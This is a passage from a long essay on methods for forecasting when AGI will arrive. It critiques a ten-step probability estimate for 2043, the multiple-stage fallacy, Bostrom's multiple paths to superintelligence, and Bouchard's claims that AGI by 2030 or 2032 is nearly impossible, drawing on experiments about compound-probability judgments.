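Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and named two errors that would make the method unfair, one of which is overlooking parallel paths to the same goal. They said they had avoided this error by keeping the steps general, so that any algorithm and any way of speeding up learning would count. Their one firm technical assumption was that AGI would run on transistors, a subject Sanders knew well. They reviewed six major transistor improvements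 and found that the shortest gap between first prototype and mass production was about twelve years.

They said they had also avoided the other error, which is to use ordinary probabilities where the method requires conditional ones. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world, and Sanders said that without this assumption his figure for chips would have been far below 46%. They also judged some steps less likely to succeed in such a world, because they expected governments to regulate more and rivals to be more ready for war once people saw AGI coming.

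One objection from readers was simply mistaken. It held that people may multiply probabilities only when the events are independent. In fact the rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

is exact however closely the events are related. Correlation causes an error only if the forecaster's "given A" figure does not really take A into account.

### Whether AGI needs all ten steps

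In a long online discussion, critics questioned whether several of the steps were necessary, and Sanders answered most of them.

Critics doubted the learning step most. One noted that people learn most physical skills within ten years and that developers can already train tens of thousands of copies of a system in parallel. Even if this only made learning ten times faster, it would be enough. Another observed that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had taught itself in three days to play Go better than any human. Sanders replied that a computer can simulate Go perfectly but not a street, so companies had spent billions on test driving and their cars still learned more slowly than teenagers. He also pointed out that boards rarely appoint chief executives with under two years' experience, however clever they are. A delay in learning would matter if AGI appeared in 2038, leaving four years to train it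 for every job, but much less if it appeared in 2030.

One critic argued that how good a robot body an AI needs depends on how capable the AI is, so very capable software might manage with existing robots. Sanders answered that plenty of intelligent people would operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies rarely hire them to do so, which suggests that the robot bodies are a real obstacle. This is good evidence about robots under human-level control, but the critic was talking about AI more capable than humans.

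The algorithm step has a different weakness, because nobody could say exactly what it meant. One critic declined to give his own figure because he could not tell whether an algorithm would count if it produced AGI only with an absurd amount of computing. Two participants then considered a hypothetical training run of 10⁵⁰ operations, far beyond anything physically possible. One gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2023 would produce AGI with that much computing, and the other, Sanders, gave 0.0% for the first attempt. The step fails the test that Tetlock and colleagues apply to forecasting questions, because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what "algorithms for AGI" included.

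Sanders clarified that the 60% was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". But that makes the first step overlap with the next two, which are about learning time and computing cost. If the algorithms already meet that condition, those steps are less difficult, and 40% and 16% look too low as conditional probabilities.

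### Strength in one step and weakness in another

A more basic criticism applies even if all the conditional probabilities are right. Multiplying them gives the chance that every step happens, which is lower than the chance of transformative AGI if success on one step can make up for failure on another. Suppose a student takes five exams and is equally likely to score above or below 50 on each. If she must score above 50 on every exam to pass the course, her chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If she only needs to average above 50, her chance is 1 in 2, because a good mark can make up for a bad one.

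One critic, using five bell curves instead of exams, argued that AGI is more like the average, because better algorithms make up for slower chips and more chips for inefficient algorithms. Sanders replied that the paper used conditional probabilities, but the exam example shows that this doesn't answer the objection.

This criticism is weaker against the computing-cost step, where the paper combines every level of software efficiency with every level of hardware improvement, so large gains in one can make up for small gains in the other. The critic had overlooked this at first and withdrew part of his complaint.

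The paper allows for much less of this between steps. An AGI cheap enough to pass the cost step must use little computing, so running millions of them should take fewer chips. But three of the seven levels in the chip step, with 43% of the probability, assume a need for 100 million wafers or more. By the paper's figures, running enough AIs to do a tenth of the world's work would take at most 30 million. Only training could require the larger amounts, and the upper estimate for that is a billion wafers. Training might need that many, but 43% is a high probability to give such a large need if researchers have already made AGI run on so little computing.

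### Whether early AGI would speed up the rest

Sanders thought his main disagreement with his critics was about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI systems short of transformative AGI can do research, they might improve the algorithms, reduce the computing cost and design better robots, all before 2043. One advance would then make several later steps more likely.

Sanders expected a smaller effect. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time, he said, and automating half their work would give it the output of 800 people, which would help but not transform anything. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Even human-level AI that cost as much as human workers might change little at first, since AI companies could already hire many more clever people and chose not to. A critic replied that such a system would be worth three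 or four human workers because it never sleeps, and that companies could copy it at will. Sanders agreed that it would have immense economic value but doubted that it would bring transformative AGI overnight.

The time it takes to build factories and power stations supports his caution. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a chip plant takes three to five years to build, and that carmakers waited about as long for the chip shortage of 2020 to end, even though they were losing billions. The critics' argument applies more to the steps on algorithms and computing cost, where a program can be improved without building anything. Together with learning speed, those steps have three of the lowest figures in the calculation, so even a moderate speed-up there would change the total.

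### The derailment steps

According to the paper, there is a 38% chance that none of the five derailing events delays AGI past 2043, and so a 62% chance that at least one does. Critics asked what sort of world the 62% figure implies.

If the 62% describes a world in which the first five steps have already succeeded, it is much too high. Companies would already be making cheap AGI, robots and enough chips, so a war could hardly prevent them from existing. The paper also gives those five steps only about a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043. If they did succeed, it would probably be just before the deadline, leaving little time for a pandemic or a depression.

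Sanders said he instead meant the first five figures as the chance of reaching transformative AGI if no disaster interferes, and the last five as the chance that none does in a world otherwise on course. On this reading the multiplication makes sense, and a pandemic in 2025 could count. He also stressed that 70% was the chance of avoiding a war that delays AGI past 2043, not the chance of avoiding any war.

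However, the figures should reflect that world. A critic pointed out that if companies had greatly expanded chip production, Taiwan would probably matter less than it does today. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are now. The same critic argued that strict regulation would also slow progress in algorithms and hardware, so if both had advanced quickly, there was probably little strict regulation.

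The most damaging objection was that the paper includes events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. The critic suggested three: an international race like the one to the moon, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in the technology. If each had a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the deadline, the overall probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. If each had a 1% chance, it would rise to about 3%.

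The critic made up these percentages for illustration. He also recognised that a disaster could easily delay AGI past 2043, while a boom might not bring it forward enough if it would otherwise be decades late. But when the calculated total is as low as 0.4%, even a small chance left out of the calculation can be larger than that total. Sanders replied that he and his co-author had not set aside any probability for such events, but that doing so was "very reasonable" and gives much higher numbers.

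### What has happened since 2023

Chip production has grown much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered likely. Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $16 billion a year in early 2023, and they thought it aggressive to assume that sales would keep growing by 50% a year. At that rate, sales would have reached about $60 billion a year by mid-2026. In the quarter to July 2026 they were $89 billion, an annual rate of about $356 billion, according to the Fortune article *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Part of the increase comes from higher prices, so the number of wafers has grown less than revenue.

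The paper also expressed doubt that a single company could raise $100 billion for AGI research. Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* that Amazon alone planned to invest about that much in 2026. The figure covers all of Amazon's capital projects, but it makes the paper's assumptions about what investors will fund seem too cautious. Both developments suggest that 46% was low for the chip step.

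The evidence on AI research is less clear. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Early systems are therefore speeding up some of the work, as the critics predicted, but they have not yet replaced the researchers.

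No one can directly test the $25 limit, because no system does nearly all human jobs, but what AI can do with little computing is some evidence. By the paper's estimate, matching one brain's computing would take at least 100,000 H100 chips. OpenAI can't be using nearly that many for each ChatGPT subscriber, yet GPT-6 Astra has solved problems that few mathematicians could. OpenAI may have used far more computing for the hardest problems, and mathematics is only one of the thousands of skills that the definition covers. Still, results like this are a reason to give each of the lowest levels of computing need a probability above 10%.

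A critic had made the same argument about driving in 2023. If driving takes 1% of the brain, the paper's method implies that a car needs 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPS, but by his estimate self-driving cars were using about 10¹⁴. Sanders answered that the cars drove less well than people, especially on unfamiliar roads, and that a range as wide as the paper's would barely have included 10¹⁴. He admitted that his reasoning on this point was "motivated". He also said that if the brain estimate were ten to a hundred times too high, the 16% should rise by 10 to 20 percentage points, which would bring the overall probability to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

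To his credit, Sanders said in advance how progress in driving would change his mind. Driverless taxis all over the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere would fit his expectations. Taxis that still struggled with crowded car parks would make him more sceptical, and rapid expansion across all countries would make him much less sceptical. So far, Waymo's service in a handful of American cities, with remote staff to help the cars, gives him little reason to change his view in either direction.

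### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several critics dismissed the calculation as an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The alleged error is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a modest probability, multiply them and take the tiny result seriously. Yudkowsky says people can make almost any event look unlikely this way, including events that later happen. In his view, they forget that an event may not need every stage, and they underestimate how much the success of early stages should change their estimates for later ones.

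In the best-known example, from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump roughly a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

A toy model shows how this can go wrong even when 50% is right for the first stage. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a candidate is a passing fad, who survives each stage with a probability of 40%, and a 20% chance that he is a serious contender, who survives each with a probability of 90%. His chance of surviving the first stage is 50%. But a candidate who survives is more likely to be a contender, so his chance rises to 58% at the second stage and 87% at the sixth. His chance of surviving all six is 11%, about seven times what Silver's method gives, because using 50% for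 every stage leaves out the evidence from the stages he has already survived.

Trump's victory alone does not prove that Silver's figure was wrong, and people remember the estimate because it failed. One participant in the discussion of the 2043 paper asked for more examples before condemning the method. He said that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who complete each stage of a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the final figure directly. The comparison has limits, because a business can measure thousands of customers at each stage, while no one has such measurements for AGI.

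Critics of conjunctive estimates usually object that they leave out other routes to the outcome. A later essay on the fallacy argued that in practice an outcome seldom happens without most of its listed stages, and that the larger error is to underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated. The essay, whose writer was 75% confident that its claims were largely correct, gives two reasons. First, one habit of thought, such as expecting technology to advance in sudden jumps, can affect a person's answer at every stage, and it is hard to set aside when imagining that the earlier answers were wrong. Second, people tend to make these estimates because somebody disagrees with them. If the opponent turns out to be right about the first three stages, the forecaster should trust the opponent more about the fourth, even without understanding why the opponent was right. Similarly, a trader who has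 lost money on three different shares in three days has reason to hesitate on the fourth, however good the argument for it.

The essay's evidence came from a small set of reviews of Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether AI might seize power, a report that also multiplies conditional probabilities. Reviewers had given probabilities for six stages. In 13 of the 15 pairs of stages, the correlation was positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high figure for one stage tended to give a high figure for the other. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

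The writer told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent, so the 0.4% is wrong. The writer had also left out one reviewer and assumed several of another's figures, and wondered in a footnote whether the data would have appeared if they had pointed the other way. The correlations show that reviewers who are optimistic about one stage tend to be optimistic about others, but not that any reviewer's conditional probabilities were too low. The case for underrated correlation therefore depends on the reasoning, and the writer had seen no good evidence that multiplying stages usually gives answers that are too low.

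A reader of the essay replied with a joke that argues against multiplying the probabilities of many stages by doing exactly that, so anyone it convinces has accepted the method. In the joke, a forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six stages, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the later ones, which are harder to imagine. Multiplying these gives only an 8% chance that the whole model is sound.

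Both explanations partly apply to the 2043 estimate. Correlation matters among the first five steps because rapid AI progress would help with all of them. Missing routes matter more for the derailment steps, where the critic's three examples raised the total by far more than any correction to a single figure.

### When multiplying steps is sound

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right answer if the outcome requires every step, each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding, and the forecaster adds the chance of reaching the outcome in other ways. "Companies must make enough chips" is a real requirement, but "wafer production must reach 100 million" is not, because better software could reduce the number needed. When two quantities can make up for each other, the forecaster should estimate them together and ask how often the combination is good enough, as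 the paper does for hardware and software in its cost step.

The second condition is hard to meet by effort alone, but it helps to write a short description of the world after each step succeeds. By the sixth step of the 2043 calculation, researchers have built AGI that learns faster than people, it costs less than most workers, and factories are making tens of millions of robots. If the question about war in Taiwan still feels familiar at that point, the forecaster is probably picturing today's world.

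Another check is to merge steps, since dividing a risk into parts should not change its size. Together, the five derailment steps imply a 62% chance that some disaster or decision delays AGI past 2043 in a world otherwise on course for it. A forecaster who accepts those five estimates but would have answered 30% to the single question is being inconsistent, and should decide which view to give up before multiplying the probabilities.

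## Several routes to the same milestone

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps underestimates the probability of an outcome that people could reach another way. A disjunctive estimate includes several routes to a milestone, any one of which is enough, so the total is at least as high as the probability of the most likely route. Nick Bostrom reasoned this way in *Superintelligence* (2014).

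### Bostrom's five paths

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, two chapter summaries for an online reading group, list his five paths to it:

- artificial intelligence, in which people develop intelligent software
- whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a human brain in great detail and run a model of it on a computer
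- biological enhancement of human thinking, for example by genetic engineering
- brain-computer interfaces
- well-organised networks of intelligent agents

He argues that having several possible paths makes it more likely that people will eventually reach the milestone. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he called human-level machine intelligence very likely if science and technology keep progressing, but said nobody knows which path will get there first. He had no strong opinion about how long it would take. AI researchers in one survey had put the chance at 50% by 2050, which he thought reasonable as long as people allowed for much earlier and much later dates.

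Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's argument and still forecast that AGI will not arrive by 2035. Suppose five independent paths each have a 50% chance of succeeding eventually, but only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2035. The chance that at least one eventually succeeds is 97%, but the chance that at least one succeeds by 2035 is about 5%.

The paths must also lead to the milestone in the forecast. Genetically enhanced scientists might count as a superintelligence, but they would not be an AI. Only the first two paths lead directly to a machine that thinks as well as a person. The others could still speed up AI research, and Bostrom expected smarter people to make faster progress in computer science.

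Bostrom thought some of the five paths were more promising than others. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes his doubts about brain implants, which he thought would help patients far more easily than they would make healthy people smarter. Brain emulation needs fine enough scanning, a way to turn the scans into a model, and computers that can run it. Bostrom thought steady progress could supply all three by very roughly mid-century. The physicist Richard Jones argued that the model would have to simulate individual molecules, which would make the project infeasible.

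Experts disagreed about brain emulation too. Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers chose emulation, but 46% of those at AGI conferences did.

Another possible route is to repeat evolution inside a computer. Bostrom estimated that this would take a year on computers running at 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS. A member of the reading group calculated in 2014 that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS for a year, at least ten billion times too little. Even so, the reader gave more than a 1% chance that a good theory of evolution would make the project feasible with the hardware of the time, because researchers might find enormous shortcuts. Another reader objected that Bostrom's estimate left out the computation needed to test each simulated creature,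 which is usually the largest part. The probability that this route succeeds therefore depends mostly on how wrong the estimate of the required computation might be, and in which direction.

### How to combine the routes

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of reaching the milestone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. This figure can change a great deal if the routes are not independent.

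| How three 20% routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds | Confidence that the milestone will not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| They all succeed or all fail | 20% | 80% |
| They are independent | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| At most one can succeed | 60% | 40% |

The routes would succeed or fail together if they all depended on the same invention and had no other obstacles. At most one could succeed if each relied on a different theory of what AI lacks and only one of the theories could be true.

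The formula also helps to check a confident "no". Someone who is 95% sure that none of five equally likely, independent routes will succeed by a deadline is giving each about a 1% chance. If that seems too low for even one of them, 95% is too high.

### What AI routes have in common

Routes to AI are rarely independent. Brain emulation and simulated evolution both need huge amounts of computing, so a chip shortage would delay both. An economic slump could cut funding for every route, and a law against building human-level machines would probably cover them all. Bostrom expected superintelligence unless some catastrophe happened first, and that exception also applies to every route.

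Different approaches may also depend on the same missing idea. For example, if nobody knows how a machine could keep learning from experience without losing what it already knows, three companies with different designs may all fail for that reason. Brain emulation is less exposed to this problem because, as Bostrom noted, it needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. It therefore adds more to the overall chance of reaching the milestone than another software project with the same chance of success would.

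Suppose three routes to a milestone all require computing to become cheap enough by the deadline, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, each route has an independent 40% chance of success. Each route then has a 20% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%, compared with 48.8% if the routes were fully independent. With ten such routes the chance is just under 50%, compared with 89% for ten fully independent ones. Adding more routes can't raise the total above 50%, the chance that computing becomes cheap enough.

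A long list of routes can therefore mislead as badly as a long list of steps. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of twelve routes because she can't rule any of them out, and treats them as independent, her total is 46%. Splitting one route into several and giving each part its own 5% raises the total further, though the development is no more likely than before. The ten-step estimate for 2043 is vulnerable to the opposite error, because adding steps lowers the final probability.

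Routes can overlap in less obvious ways. Bostrom expected work on brain emulation to lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some principles from the brain, before anyone managed a full emulation. If so, a forecaster who listed emulation and neuromorphic AI separately might have counted some of the same successes twice. Competition has the opposite effect. If investors can fund only one of two expensive projects, the failure of one makes the other more likely to get funding, so the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the formula for independent routes would give.

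People often mention other routes when someone criticises the leading method. In the comments on *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought that simply making AI models larger would not produce AGI, but still expected AGI "quite soon anyway, by other routes", such as combining existing components of a human-like mind. This is a sound reply to a sceptic who has argued only against larger models. But to justify "quite soon", the reader also needs evidence that the other routes are close to working and do not have the same problem as larger models.

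### Experiments on compound events

Even with simple gambles, people get both kinds of estimate wrong. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose which events to bet on. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three of the bets, in which players drew marbles from a bag and put each one back before drawing again.

| Bet | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
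|---|---|---|
| Draw red once | 50% | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row | 90% | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on drawing red seven times in a row to betting on drawing red once, and preferred betting on drawing red once to betting on drawing red at least once in seven tries. Both times they chose the less likely event.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by "anchoring", in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. Here they start from the chance of red on one draw, and adjust too little down from 90% for seven reds in a row and too little up from 10% for at least one red. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect. In another experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of UN member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped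 at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* applies this to planning and risk. People overestimate the chance that a new product will succeed, because success requires a series of things to go right. They underestimate the chance that a nuclear reactor will fail, since the failure of any essential part is enough. Reaching a milestone that has several routes is like the reactor failing, because only one route has to work. Someone who judges by intuition will probably underestimate the chance that at least one route works, and so be too confident that the milestone won't be reached.

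Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people often judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, though it can never be less likely. Their answers looked roughly like averages of the two likelihoods, and they had not misread "or" as "one but not both". A forecaster who made this error might give AI software a 20% chance and brain emulation 2%, then put the chance of either at about 11%, though it can't be below 20%.

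### Naming the possibilities

People also judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen, and less likely when the alternative is described that way. Tversky and Koehler (1994) report both effects in *Support Theory* and call this kind of listing "unpacking".

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus three more named diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The second group gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities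 as the first group's "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for between one and ten years, or live for more than ten. Exactly one had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in published medical data, so naming a possibility does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

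The error disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students in Toronto read about the same man. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die there. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This suggests that asking whether something will *not* happen does not by itself bias the answer. It matters more which side of the question someone has described in detail.

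### Why a product can still be too low

Bar-Hillel found that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions, while critics of the multiple-stage fallacy argue that multiplying the probabilities of steps gives answers that are too low. Both can be right because they are about different ways of making an estimate. The people in Bar-Hillel's experiment knew the chance of each draw but judged the chance of all seven together by intuition. Multiplying would have given them the right answer, 48%. Someone who multiplies through the steps towards AGI avoids that error but has to guess each conditional probability. If those guesses are too low, or the list leaves out a route, the result will be too low even if the multiplication is correct.

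People tend to overestimate the probability that many conditions will all be met, so the correct figure, found by multiplying the conditions' probabilities together, should often seem surprisingly low. To show that a figure is too low, a critic has to find an error in one of those probabilities or a route to the milestone that the forecast left out, rather than rely on intuition.

Unpacking may explain how some of the inputs become too low. Each step in a list of ten necessary steps is also a way to fail. Naming a war, a pandemic and a depression may make failure seem more likely, just as naming appendicitis did for the doctors. Naming five paths to superintelligence may make success seem more likely, so two careful people could disagree partly because one listed obstacles and the other listed routes. None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

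Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. An AI forecaster could do this by listing the main obstacles and the main routes before giving any probabilities. It also helps to ask which route will reach the milestone first by the deadline, with "none" as one of the answers. A forecaster might answer 30% for AI software, 2% for brain emulation, 5% for a route not on the list and 63% for none. Exactly one of these answers will be right, so the figures must add up to 100%. The forecaster can then add the first three to get a 37% chance of reaching the milestone, without assuming that the routes are independent.

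### Two routes that share a step

Most real forecasts combine steps that must all happen with alternative routes to the same outcome. Suppose people could reach human-level AI by a deadline either with a new learning algorithm or by turning a detailed map of the brain into a working model, and both routes also need cheap computing. Cheap computing has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If it does, the algorithm and the brain map each have a 60% chance, independent of each other. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

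| Is computing cheap enough? | Does the algorithm work? | Does the brain map work? | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Milestone missed | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | Milestone reached | 30% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Milestone reached | 12% |
| Yes | No | No | Milestone missed | 8% |

The chance of reaching the milestone is 42%. A forecaster who treated all three steps as necessary would multiply them and get 18%. One who considered only the algorithm would get 30%. One who considered both routes but forgot that they share a step would calculate 1 − 0.7² and get 51%. These forecasters agree about how hard each step is and disagree only about how the steps fit together.

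The tree also shows how much each piece of news should change the forecast. Proof that the algorithm could never work would lower the chance of reaching the milestone from 42% to 30%, because the brain map might still succeed. The chance would fall to zero if computing did not become cheap enough, and rise to 84% if it did. A sceptic with strong evidence against one method should therefore be less confident that the milestone won't be reached by the date than one with equally strong evidence against the shared step.

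In a real forecast, every probability in the tree must refer to the same deadline, and sequential steps must all fit before it. If the brain map takes fifteen years to make and nobody can start until computing is cheap, that route adds nothing to the probability of reaching the milestone within ten years, even if it is almost certain to work eventually.

### When no known route works

A sceptic who has good evidence against every known route still has to allow for routes that nobody has thought of. Rutherford's measurements, for example, covered accelerators but not chain reactions. The chance that the milestone will not be reached is the chance that every known route fails, multiplied by the chance that no unknown route succeeds in time given that the known ones have failed.

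The second figure is easy to overestimate. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking when some of its dangers "simply do not come to mind", and people may also underestimate the chance of success when they don't know all the ways to succeed. The Stanford doctors gave "none of the above" too little probability compared with the diagnoses it contained, even though they had studied those diseases. An AI forecaster's "some other method" also includes ideas that no one has had yet.

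A short deadline makes it easier to be confident in "no" because a new idea takes time to develop. Suppose the known routes have a combined 1% chance of reaching the milestone by the deadline, and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody discovers a new route that would reach it four years later. If the deadline is five years away, only a discovery in the first year would be early enough, so a forecaster can be about 97% confident in "no". Confidence would fall to about 65% with a deadline 25 years away, even if the known routes still had only a 1% chance, because a discovery in any of the first 21 years would be early enough.

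The four-year delay matters as much as the deadline. It matches the time between the discovery of fission and the first reactor, but software can be developed faster. With a one-year delay, confidence in the five-year forecast falls from 97% to about 91%. The calculation also assumes that nobody has already found the new route, but an outsider may not know what a company is testing. AlphaGo's success came with almost no warning.

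If a forecast has no short deadline, a sceptic needs a limit that rules out unknown routes as well as known ones, as conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine. No equally general law can rule out human-level intelligence, because human brains already have it. A sceptic could still argue from physics that machines of a certain cost or speed are impossible, but would have to show that the limit holds for every design, not just those people have tried.

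## Claims that AGI by 2030 or 2032 is almost impossible

Yarrow Bouchard, a Canadian blogger, has argued against near-term AGI in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers expect AGI within a few years. She published *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025) under her first name on 6 April 2025, and *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) on 16 October. Both forecasts are still open.

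### Two forecasts and a strict definition

In the 2030 post, Bouchard forecast that AGI would not exist on the first day of 2030 and would "still not be imminent". She gave no probability and did not define AGI. The second part of the forecast is hard to score because she did not say how near AGI would have to be to count as imminent, or how anyone could tell.

She was more exact in October. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, lower than the chance of Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, winning the US presidency in 2028. She was more than 95% confident in that figure. By AGI she meant a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as people do, and at least matches them in four ways:

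- data efficiency, so that if a person can learn something from one example, the AI can too
- reliability
- adaptability to unfamiliar problems
- the ability to produce new and creative ideas

Her later figures are lower still. In a November 2025 follow-up, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, she wrote that her best guess for the end of 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000. In a later comment, Bouchard called AGI "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade", which averages less than 1 in 100,000 a year.

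The strict definition makes these forecasts more likely to come true. An AI that did most office work but needed a thousand examples where a person needs one would not count as AGI. One reader of the October post thought the bar was too high, because such a system could still automate all human work. Another joked that an AI could wipe out humanity and still not count as AGI. Bouchard replied that a system that copes badly with novelty could not do the work of scientists or journalists. The definition therefore includes part of her argument, that nothing less than human-like learning would be enough.

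### Learning quickly and coping with novelty

Bouchard argues mainly that current AI learns far too slowly. Her example in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* is AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that imitated recordings of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even if a human professional played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, she reasons, that would total about 23 years of play, so the human would still learn more than 2,500 times faster.

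She argues that developers can't make up the difference with more data and computing. For many skills, such as psychotherapy and private negotiation, few recordings exist to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward, and developers have already increased the computing they use for this many times over. She cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating that increase would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year and would improve the models only modestly.

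Ord's calculation is a strong reason to doubt that one method can keep growing at its past rate. But like Rutherford's measurements, it covers only one method, and a more efficient way of training would avoid the limit. The AlphaStar comparison is weaker because a person who first plays StarCraft already knows what armies, walls and shortages are, while AlphaStar knew only the game. A fairer comparison would measure how many examples an AI that already has many skills needs to learn another.

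Readers also argued that AI could make up for slow learning in other ways. One said that a system a hundred times faster and a thousand times cheaper than a person could read every clinical trial ever published and rank the treatments by cost and benefit, without needing to think like a doctor. Bouchard answered that such projects would be useful but would not automate all human work, and asked why language models had not already done them.

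Some of her examples of failure with new problems have held up better than others. In November 2025 she asked why, in all the text that language models had produced, there was not one correct and original idea in any academic field. By the middle of 2026, the forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* was describing AI proving dozens of obscure theorems. The forecaster had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and at first judged this prediction clearly wrong but later found the result more ambiguous. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, but at least one of the 722 very probably contains a correct new result.

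Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can often check whether an answer is right. Bouchard had pointed out that software can't grade most intellectual work. The mathematical results therefore weaken her claim about "any" field more than they weaken her doubts about management, journalism and social work.

In other examples, the result depended on who ran the test. In May 2025 she reported that OpenAI's o4-mini could not play hangman. It had chosen "schmaltziness" and told her that the word contained none of the letters A, E, I, O, U and Y. Another forum user, Ben West, tried both roles in the game and found that the model played well. The model could evidently play, but not reliably. This still counts as a failure under her definition, which requires human reliability, but developers may find unreliability easier to fix than a missing ability.

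### Driverless cars and doubtful experts

In the 2030 post, Bouchard called progress on problems such as autonomous driving "dismal". She later argued that driving is routine work, so if AI can't take it over, it should have even less success with science or politics. When a reader cited Waymo's published safety data, she said that she would have to study it, but that safety is only part of driving well, since a parked car is perfectly safe. She also pointed to Waymo's limited service areas and its remote staff.

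She is right that driverless cars have replaced few drivers, but AI does not learn tasks in order of how difficult people find them, as GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic showed. Slow progress with cars is therefore weaker evidence about computer work than about physical work.

Her argument from expert opinion uses a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. A reader quoted in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* replied that most of these experts could still put the chance at 10% or more, since people call a 10% chance unlikely. The survey question also set no deadline and covered only current approaches.

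Bouchard says that most experts and superforecasters expect AGI much later than her opponents do, which is true of their median dates. But a late median does not imply a near-zero chance of an early arrival. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance, at least ten times her figure for 2032. In November she said she didn't want to move her forecast towards anybody else's. That is reasonable, but it means the experts she cites lend little support to her 0.1% forecast.

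Some of her reasons are about the people who expect AGI soon. She described them as an insular subculture whose members say "increasingly small numbers to each other". Steven Byrnes, who also doubts that today's models will scale up to AGI, replied that he had recently discussed that view with a couple of dozen AI safety researchers. He said nearly all were keen to hear it and most had substantive counterarguments, though a few newcomers had never considered it. Even an insular group can be right about when AGI will arrive, so this argument should carry little weight.

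### From a new idea to a working system

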